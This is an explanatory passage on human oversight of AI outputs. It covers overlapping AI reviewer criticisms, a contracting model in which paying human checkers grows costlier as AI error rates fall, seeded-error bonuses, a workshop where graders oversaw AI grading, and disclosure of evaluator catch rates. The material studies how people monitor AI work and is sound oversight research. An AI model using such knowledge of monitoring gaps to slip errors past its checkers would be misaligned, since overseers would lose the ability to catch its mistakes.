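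AI reviewers could also join the committee, but several of them may add less variety than several people. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared reviews of scientific papers and found that two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same point 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers. For an AI and a human, the figure was 5.1%, so adding one AI to a human panel reduced variety only slightly. These figures cover only the criticisms reviewers made, and two reviewers who raise different problems may still miss the same serious flaw.

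People can also trust an answer too readily when AI systems agree on it. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, teams were more likely to abandon a correct answer when both AI advisers gave the same wrong one.

### Why vigilance gets more expensive as AI improves

A test shows how well people check when they are trying, but they may not try as hard at work. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, Wharton business school professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon have modelled why motivating overseers costs more as AI gets more reliable. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

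Yin and colleagues set out a version of the model. An AI makes an error with probability *p*, and a worker who puts in effort *e* catches a share *q(e)* of the errors. The final output is therefore correct with probability

1 − p + p × q(e)

Suppose the employer pays a worker R for each correct output. A worker who approves everything earns R most of the time, because the AI is usually right. Checking increases the worker's pay only when the AI is wrong, so the expected reward for checking shrinks as the AI's error rate, *p*, falls.

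In the simplest case, effort e equals the share of errors caught, so q(e) = e, and the worker's time and trouble cost e²/2 dollars per output. The worker chooses the effort that maximises expected pay minus this cost, which gives e = R × p. To get the worker to catch 80% of errors, the employer has to pay R = 0.8/p.

| AI's error rate | Payment needed per correct output |
|---|---|
| 10% | $8 |
| 1% | $80 |
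| 0.1% | $800 |

The effort itself costs the worker only 32 cents per output. Nearly all the money pays for answers that the AI got right anyway.

Yin and colleagues prove that no payment rule based only on the accuracy of the final output can avoid this problem completely. But with more complicated rules, the minimum they derive grows only with the logarithm of 1/p, so it would triple rather than rise a hundredfold as the error rate p fell from 10% to 0.1%. The cost of vigilance therefore has to rise, but it might rise much more slowly than the table suggests.

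Their solution is to seed errors and pay a bonus for correcting them. If the employer plants a wrong AI answer in 5% of tasks and pays $16 for each one corrected, the worker in the example again chooses to catch 80% of errors. The average bonus is 0.05 × 0.8 × $16, or 64 cents per task, however rarely the AI makes real mistakes. The employer must also pay to create the seeded errors.

This result comes from mathematics and simulations rather than an experiment with workers. The model also leaves out false alarms, because its workers either correct an AI error or accept the AI's answer. In a task with two possible answers, a real worker could earn every bonus by always choosing the opposite of what the AI said. An employer would therefore need to penalise wrong changes as well as reward right ones.

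Giving people less to check also reduces the cost. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people put in less effort when they saw that the AI was confident. The best policy in the study was to automate those cases and leave the uncertain ones to people. An employer who did this would still need to check a random sample of the confident answers, or nobody would find out when they were wrong.

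### Experts who redid the work

The participants in the workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* did far more than their task required, unlike the worker in the model, who does as little as the pay allows. The researchers asked 12 people with grading experience in computer science or psychology to oversee an AI system that had graded student tests. Each had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer.

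Most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They soon found they couldn't finish, and many felt frustrated or thought the AI had only created extra work. One psychologist knew the job was to oversee the AI but said the layout of the answers had brought back "old habits of grading exams".

Participants then suggested checking only some of the answers, but differed on which ones. Some would check unusual answers and those with no marks or full marks, where they expected the AI to do worse. Others wanted to find students who had failed by mistake, or to check whatever was easiest or most enjoyable. These choices affect which errors overseers catch. An overseer who looks only for mistaken fails will miss students who passed by mistake, and the answers that are easiest to check may be ones the AI rarely gets wrong.

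The paper reports no catch rates, so it is unclear whether regrading found more errors than selective checking would have. Participants had also hardly ever used AI for grading, and people with more experience of it might have started differently. But the workshops suggest that subject experts don't automatically know how to oversee a system that produces more work than they can check. A realistic test would give candidates more outputs than they have time to check and count the errors left in the whole batch, including those in outputs they chose not to read.

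Some of the participants' own designs would encourage selective checking. One group wanted to start with the answers the AI was least confident about. Two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each answer, so that overseers would not feel they had to check them all.

### What organisations disclose about their evaluators

The studies of AI training and oversight described earlier mostly identify their evaluators by background, such as years of Python experience or a category on the recruitment website Prolific. Readers can't tell from these descriptions how many errors such people catch or how often they reject good answers.

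Data-labelling companies often measure performance more directly. According to Yin and colleagues, they mix "gold" items, which have known answers, with ordinary tasks and use the results to screen workers, weight their labels, and set bonuses or penalties. But a gold item tests oversight only if the worker sees a wrong answer from the AI, because a worker who copies a right answer will pass.

Researchers have not settled how best to use such scores in training AI models. *Cognitive Science*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, asks whether training would improve if developers gave less weight to poorly calibrated evaluators or combined the judgements of several. It also calls for trials of people auditing the work of AI agents. These auditors may be unfamiliar with the code and will see very few real problems among many harmless actions.

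Developers could make their evaluators easier to assess by publishing catch rates and false-alarm rates for each type of error, along with how many errors they seeded and how they made them. Readers could then distinguish a team that caught 80% of 20 obvious mistakes from one that caught 60% of 500 mistakes drawn from the model's own work.
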